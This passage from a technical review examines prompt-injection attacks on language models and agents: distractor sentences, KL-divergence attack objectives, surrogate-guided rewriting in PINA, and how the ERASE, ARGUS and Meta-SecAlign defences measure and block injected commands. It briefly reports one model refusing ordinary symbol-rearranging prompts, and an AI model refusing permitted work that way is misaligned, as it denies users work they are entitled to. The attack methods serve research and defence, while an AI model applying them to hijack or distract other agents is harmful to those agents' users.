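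The rates for single sentences are more informative. On R1, the misleading question doubled the error rate and the financial advice multiplied it by 1.7, while the fact about cats seems to have had no effect. Even the doubled rate is only about three wrong answers per 100 problems.

The sentences had a larger effect on length. OpenAI's o1 wrote more than 1.5 times as much as it had on the original problem for 26.4% of the altered problems, and R1 did so for 28.0%. Some of these increases would occur without the sentences, since reasoning length varies from run to run. Still, an attacker could use the sentences to raise a target's costs without changing its answers.

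Smaller models remain easier to distract. In *DAGGER*, which adds distractors to problems in Bangla, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. Sentences about people or things related to the problem caused the most errors, which agrees with G2PIA's low success rates at the lowest cosines.

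The closest tests on leading models alter the input in other ways. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserts unnecessary steps into a chain of reasoning and asks the model to continue. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed within one point of the original, while that of the older GPT-4o-mini fell by four points. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranges the text of mathematics problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mostly because the model refused to process prompts that required rearranging symbols.

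In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning itself protects a model. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic and competition problems with a marked passage that the models had been told to ignore. The attacker used this passage to try to elicit a specific wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct result. For a given attack strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the models used more computation for reasoning. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in web pages.

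Some attacks grew stronger before they weakened, probably because a model needs some reasoning to work out the answer the attacker wanted, which was seven times the correct one. Zaremba and colleagues also found an attack that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable. These models were told to ignore the passage, an advantage that a model facing G2PIA does not have.

Distraction therefore still works on small open models, but probably has little effect on the best reasoning models when the question is otherwise clear. The evidence for the second claim is indirect because *Fragile Thoughts* and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* don't add irrelevant sentences to questions. Neither paper covers models released after early 2026.

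### Why these rates can't be compared with G2PIA's

G2PIA's success rates are untargeted, while most of those above are targeted. A result from Geng and colleagues shows how much the two measures can differ. They added a plain instruction to questions from SQuAD2.0 and recorded how often the model carried out the injected task and how often it still answered the question correctly. The last column applies G2PIA's formula to those accuracies.

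| Model | Targeted ASR | Untargeted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 48 |

GPT-5 often answered the question and carried out the attacker's task in the same reply. It was more vulnerable than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by the targeted measure but much less vulnerable by the untargeted one. Both measures were applied to the same replies, so the difference comes entirely from the definition of success.

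The closest comparison for G2PIA's 69% to 81% on SQuAD2.0 with the OpenAI models of 2024 is 19%, not the 70% for a plain instruction on GPT-5. Even that comparison isn't fair, because the attacks, models and scoring all differ.

Two targeted success rates may not be comparable either. GPT-5's 70% here and its 4.7% in AgentDojo are both targeted rates, but adding a link or a false statement to an answer is much easier than making an agent call the right tool with the right parameters. In *LongPIBench*, an attack can even succeed by chance. GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes with no attack, and a plain injected instruction to approve them left the rate at 27%.

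## Does output divergence track successful injection?

The KL objective helps an attacker only if injections that change the output more also succeed more often. Checking this requires estimating the divergence and recording which injections worked. Few papers report both, but recent work on an attack, a defence and the inner workings of one model gives partial answers.

### Estimating the divergence from probabilities

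The KL divergence is a sum over every possible reply, and a language model can produce infinitely many. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) therefore compares ways to estimate it from a sample. The simplest method averages ln p(y|x) − ln p(y|x′) over sampled replies to the clean input. This is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off, and can even be negative although the KL divergence never is.

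In the earlier example, where an added sentence lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.368 nats. One sampled reply gives an estimate of 0.588 if it is right and −1.609 if it is wrong, so reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 174 replies.

A popular variant adds p(y|x′)/p(y|x) − 1 to each term so that no estimate can be negative. In the example, the two possible values become 0.143 and 2.391, and their spread increases slightly. Amini and colleagues found that the variance of this version can grow without limit.

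Amini and colleagues' own method also samples replies, but at each position it calculates the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then adds up the results. They prove that this estimate is also right on average and never noisier than the simplest one. If the answer in the example is a single token, one sampled reply gives exactly 0.368. They compare two models, but the same calculation works for one model with two inputs.

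The method requires the probability of every token at every position, so it suits models with public weights. An attacker targeting a closed model can run it on a surrogate model and hope the target responds the same way.

Some researchers average the divergence over token positions instead of summing it. This makes long and short replies comparable, but it can hide a change that affects only one token. If an injection causes a divergence of 2 nats at the first token of a 100-token reply and none afterwards, the average is 0.02 nats per token.

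### Estimating it from replies alone

Someone who sees only text can still count replies, provided there are few possible answers. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, did this with sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash". The model had to fill the blank with "he" or "she", and either was acceptable. They collected at least 200 valid replies in each setting. With two outcomes, the divergence is

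KL = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) ),

where p is the share of feminine pronouns when another sentence comes first, and p₀ is the share without it. This puts the altered distribution first, the opposite order to G2PIA.

The added sentence sometimes contained a pronoun for the other person, in this case the technician. The pronoun gave no information about the customer, but it shifted the answers of all five models. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" also shifted answers, usually by less. None of these cases involved an attack, and no answer was wrong. A tester should therefore compare an injection's divergence with that of a harmless sentence, not with zero.

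Counting also introduces errors. If an added sentence has no effect, two samples of 200 replies will still differ a little, and the estimated divergence will average about 0.005 nats. With samples of 20, it will average about 0.05.

Divergence is harder to estimate when an answer is rare. If no reply to the clean input contains a feminine pronoun, p₀ is zero and the estimate is infinite as soon as one appears in the other sample. A common remedy is to add a small number to every count, but the estimate then depends on the number chosen. If feminine pronouns appear in 0 of 200 replies to the clean input and 20 of 200 in the other sample, adding 0.5 to each count gives 0.28 nats, while adding 0.01 gives 0.67.

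Counting doesn't work for longer replies, because almost every one is unique. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead compares embeddings, using a four-step test.

1. Sample the same number of replies to the clean and altered inputs, and embed each one.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every two clean replies, and between every clean reply and every altered one.
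3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that has an upper limit.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and see how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

GPT-4 was given a medical question and told to act in various roles. The doctor role gave a score of 0.22, which was within the range of chance, while the comedian role gave 0.32, which was not. The doctor score is therefore compatible with no effect, which can only be seen by comparing it with the shuffled replies.

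Embeddings place rewordings close together, so changing "12" to "The answer is 12" should change the embedding very little. However, "64 ounces" and "4 ounces" may also have similar embeddings, even though only one can be correct.

The test can show that the output changed, but not whether the change was an error. Rauba and colleagues therefore specify in advance which edits to a patient's record should alter the medical advice. For example, a new cholesterol level might alter it, but a new name should not. G2PIA's labels require the same kind of judgement.

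An attacker could use this test to choose between injections, but would have to query the target many times for each one. They would also need a stricter threshold than usual. If 20 injections all have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

### A surrogate's divergence in a real attack

*PINA* (Liu, He et al., 2026) uses the KL divergence in an attack on navigation agents, which turn written directions into movements. The attacker wants the agent to miss its destination or take a poor route, so the attack is closer to an untargeted one than to hijacking a particular action.

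The attack improves an injection over several rounds. In each round, it runs the injection on a simulated agent and gives the injection a task score, which combines the length of the route, the final distance from the destination and other measures of failure. It also runs the original and altered directions through a surrogate model, Llama 2 7B, and calculates the average KL divergence per token. Separately, it identifies key tokens, where the surrogate's highest probability or overall uncertainty changes most. It then uses the task score, the divergence and the key tokens to suggest a new wording.

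The algorithm keeps the injection with the highest task score, which measures damage to the route. It uses the KL divergence only to guide the rewriting.

An ablation tests how much the hints help. The agent is NavGPT, an indoor navigation system running on GPT-3.5. Lower values in the last two columns mean more damage.

| Hints used | ASR | Path efficiency | Similarity to intended route |
|---|---|---|---|
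| None | 69.25 | 6.12 | 35.27 |
| KL divergence only | 72.90 | 7.18 | 36.07 |
| Key tokens only | 72.90 | 5.76 | 34.90 |
| Both | 75.00 | 3.56 | 29.96 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of hint complement each other. But the attack keeps most of its success without either, and the KL divergence alone adds only 3.65 points. With the KL divergence alone, the agent's routes were also slightly better than with no hints, by both measures in the table, and the agent finished slightly closer to its destination.

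These differences may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran, but the success rates in their main comparison on the indoor agent include 18.75%, 37.50% and 75.00%, which are all multiples of one sixteenth. Tests of 16, 32 or 48 trials could produce these rates. The ablation results fit these trial counts less well. A rate of 72.90% could be 35 successes out of 48, but 69.25% does not match any whole number of successes out of 16 or 48.

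The full attack and the version without hints differ by 5.75 points. With 16 trials, that gap is smaller than the change one trial would make, and its standard error is 16 points. The standard error would be 9 points with 48 trials and still above 6 with 100, so the exact number of trials hardly matters unless it was in the hundreds.

NavGPT also performed poorly without any attack, with a path efficiency of 14.30 out of 100. The paper gives no failure rate for clean directions, so it is unclear how many failures the attack caused.

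Using Llama 2 as a surrogate for GPT-3.5 also adds uncertainty, because the two models may react differently. The formula compares position t in the original sequence with position t in the altered one. If these are positions in the instructions, inserting text shifts every later word, so the formula compares unrelated words.

PINA could test the KL objective much better than this ablation does. Every round produces both a task score and a divergence, so a researcher could calculate how closely the two correlate across hundreds of injections, but Liu and colleagues do not report this.

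### Blocking the attack and removing its influence

The clearest evidence on whether divergence tracks success comes from *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a defence paper that studies injections hidden in images, audio and video. In its audio tests, a user asks a question about a recording that contains the attacker's spoken command to output a random string of letters.

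To measure the command's influence, they replace it with silence of the same length and compare the model's next-token distributions on the two recordings. They call the result injection dependence:

D = ½ [ KL(attacked ‖ erased) + KL(erased ‖ attacked) ],

averaged over the positions in the reply. Apart from averaging the two directions, this is the attacker's KL objective with the erased recording as the clean input. Silence keeps the recording's length and timing the same, so only the content of the command differs.

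The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model that accepts audio, with and without three defences. ERASE is the paper's own defence. The figures for following the attack include partial compliance, and all columns except the last are percentages.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Followed attack | Injection dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 25.9 | 18.4 | 6.26 |
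| ARGUS | 59.4 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 5.15 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 57.1 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.432 |
| ERASE | 61.2 | 60.1 | 0.0 | 0.0095 |

Without a defence, the injection lowered the model's accuracy by almost 35 points, although the model followed the injected command only 18.4% of the time. At least 16 of those points must therefore come from replies that did not follow the command but still got the user's question wrong. The injected text distracted the model, much as G2PIA's is meant to.

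With ARGUS, the model almost never obeys the command, but most of this distraction remains. The untargeted ASR, calculated with G2PIA's formula, is 57% without a defence and 44% with ARGUS, compared with 5% for Meta-SecAlign and 2% for ERASE. A tester who checked only whether the model obeyed the attacker would rate all three defences as nearly perfect.

Dependence follows the untargeted attack success rate (ASR) much more closely than it follows how often the model obeys the attacker. Hong and colleagues report dependence for the undefended model and the same three defences on audio, images and video. Across these 12 combinations, the rank correlation between dependence and untargeted ASR is 0.93. Without a defence, dependence was higher for audio than for video (6.26 and 3.41), but the model obeyed the attacker more often in video than in audio (29.0% and 18.4%).

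This result is the best support so far for using KL divergence in an untargeted attack, but it isn't conclusive. Hong and colleagues measured dependence using 100 validation items, and accuracy using 1,000 test items with different injections. The correlation is also across defended and undefended models. An attacker needs to rank several injections by how much damage they will do to one model, and KL divergence could be much worse at that.

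Changing the injected commands also suggests that obedience and distraction are separate. Hong and colleagues replaced the request for a random string with 75 varied instructions, such as answering in another language. The undefended model followed the attacker 41.9% of the time instead of 18.4%, but its accuracy rose slightly, from 25.9% to 28.2%. The two obedience figures come from different scoring methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The model can follow some of the new commands and still answer correctly in the same reply.

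### Why blocking an attack can leave the output changed

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) defend a model by changing its activations while it generates a reply. They train a linear classifier to tell whether the model is following the user or the injection, then push the activations towards the user's side. The classifier was almost always right at most layers. But they recorded the activations after adding the corresponding answer to the input, so the classifier may partly have recognised the answers rather than which instruction the model was following.

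Pushing the activations changed what the model followed, in either direction. But when Lu and colleagues pushed just hard enough to stop every attack, accuracy did not return to its level on clean inputs. They suggest that some directions that block injections also damage the model's ability to do the task. ARGUS searches for a direction that avoids this damage, but in the audio test by Hong and colleagues it recovered only 7 of the 35 lost points.

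ARGUS also checks for an injection and intervenes only if it detects one. Erasing the command may therefore switch off the intervention, so some of the 5.15 nats may come from the defence itself. An agent that noticed an injection and warned the user would have high dependence for the same reason, even though it had behaved well.

Comparing models makes the same problem clearer. Hong and colleagues measured how far each retrained model's output diverged from the original's on the erased recording. Meta-SecAlign diverged by 56.4 nats per position, nine times the effect of the injection on the undefended model. Yet its accuracy on clean recordings was only 3.5 points below the original's, and its average on six unrelated tests was slightly higher. A model can assign very different next-token probabilities and still answer about as well, perhaps because it has learned to phrase its answers differently.

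### Turning the attack objective into a defence

ERASE trains the model to reduce the quantity that a KL-based attacker would try to increase. A frozen copy of the original model hears the erased recording, while the model in training hears the attacked one and generates a reply. At each position, the training loss is

KL( original model, erased ‖ trained model, attacked ).

Both models are identical at the start of training, so the divergence ERASE lowers is initially between the model's outputs with the injection erased and with it present. The unattacked distribution is the first argument of the divergence, as in G2PIA. Virtual adversarial training lowers a similar divergence, but ERASE uses a fixed collection of injections instead of searching for harmful changes as that method does.

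The frozen model receives the recording without the injection, and its response to the user's question gives the trained model a target besides disobeying the attacker. Where the reply's distribution at a position is the same with and without the injection, the loss at that position starts at zero and doesn't directly change the weights.

Hong and colleagues tested several alternatives, and all stopped every attack in the original test. The alternatives differed only in accuracy on attacked inputs.

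| Training signal | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|
| KL, original model first | 60.1 | 54.1 |
| KL, trained model first | 58.8 | 51.3 |
| Probability of the sampled token only | 53.1 | 44.1 |

The order of the distributions makes a small difference. Comparing whole distributions matters more, because a single sampled token gives little information about the other possible answers.

The silence in the erased recording also helped the trained model transcribe ordinary speech. When the frozen model received the original recording without the inserted time, the trained model's average word error rate on ordinary speech was 22.1% instead of 8.8%. Accuracy under attack was about the same, at 61.0%.

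SecOPD, a related training method originally designed for text, also stopped every attack and was slightly more accurate than ERASE on audio with a 7-billion-parameter model (64.2% versus 63.4%). Hong and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, so the results do not show how ERASE would perform against an attacker who knew about it. Training also requires knowing exactly where each injection is, although using the trained model does not.

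### Similar internal states, opposite actions

Divergence describes how an injection changes the output. An attacker who uses embedding distances also assumes that the model's internal workings produce different behaviour for inputs that are further apart in some vector space. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this assumption from Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers.

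They examined 90 attacks from AgentDojo, of which 28 succeeded, 30 partly succeeded and 32 failed. For each attack, they recorded the hidden state (the vector that a layer passes on) at the last token before the model's response, then averaged these vectors within each group. The averages for successful and failed attacks had a cosine similarity above 0.95, higher than either had with the average for partial successes.

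The model also had low uncertainty about its next token both when it obeyed the injection and when it didn't, but much higher uncertainty in the partial cases. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a threshold at which the model switches sharply from refusing to complying. A small internal change near such a threshold could have a large effect on the output.

A high cosine similarity between average hidden states is some evidence against using distance as a guide to success, but it is weaker than it seems. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet the sign of the second number distinguishes them. Averaging also removes the differences between individual attacks. The hidden states could therefore contain a clear signal of success that cosine similarity misses, as the classifier in *ARGUS* would suggest.

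In G2PIA, Zhang and colleagues want the altered input to be far from the clean one. Chen and colleagues also did not measure that distance. They compared successful injections with failed ones, which does not show whether one group was further from the clean input than the other.

Attention separated successful injections from failed ones better than output divergence did. Attention weights control how much each token draws on earlier ones, and successful injections received more attention than failed ones in layers 31 to 47. The measure adds up the attention on every token of the injection, so length alone may raise the score.

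To test whether attention causes success, Chen and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to the injection in selected layers. Doing this in five layers in the 31–47 range reversed 9 of the 28 successes, compared with 4 for earlier layers and 3 for later ones. The difference between 9 and 4 is only about 1.6 standard errors if the results are treated as separate samples. The researchers had also chosen those five layers because they had the largest attention differences. The other 19 attacks still worked, so the injection must often affect the model by other routes.

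Changing attention by degrees gave a more consistent pattern. Increasing attention to the injection turned 5 of the 32 failures into successes at the weakest setting and 15 at the strongest. Reducing it turned between 1 and 10 of the 28 successes into failures. This is reasonable evidence that attention contributes to success in this model.

In another test, they swapped hidden states between the first and last versions of each injection. This reversed the outcome in only 1 of 28 cases in one direction and 2 in the other. They conclude that refinement works by redirecting attention, not by changing the hidden states. But they replaced the state of only one token, at five layers. In the full experiment, 134 of the attack's 165 successes on this model needed no refinement, so their first and last versions were identical. Unless the 28 pairs came mainly from the other 31 successes, many of the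 swaps could not have changed anything.

Someone with a surrogate's weights could use attention as an attack objective, though Chen and colleagues instead suggest reducing it as a defence. Their attack rewrites injections using only the agent's visible behaviour, but the rewritten versions drew more attention in the same layers. A search guided by success can therefore exploit this mechanism without measuring attention, at least on the one model they examined.
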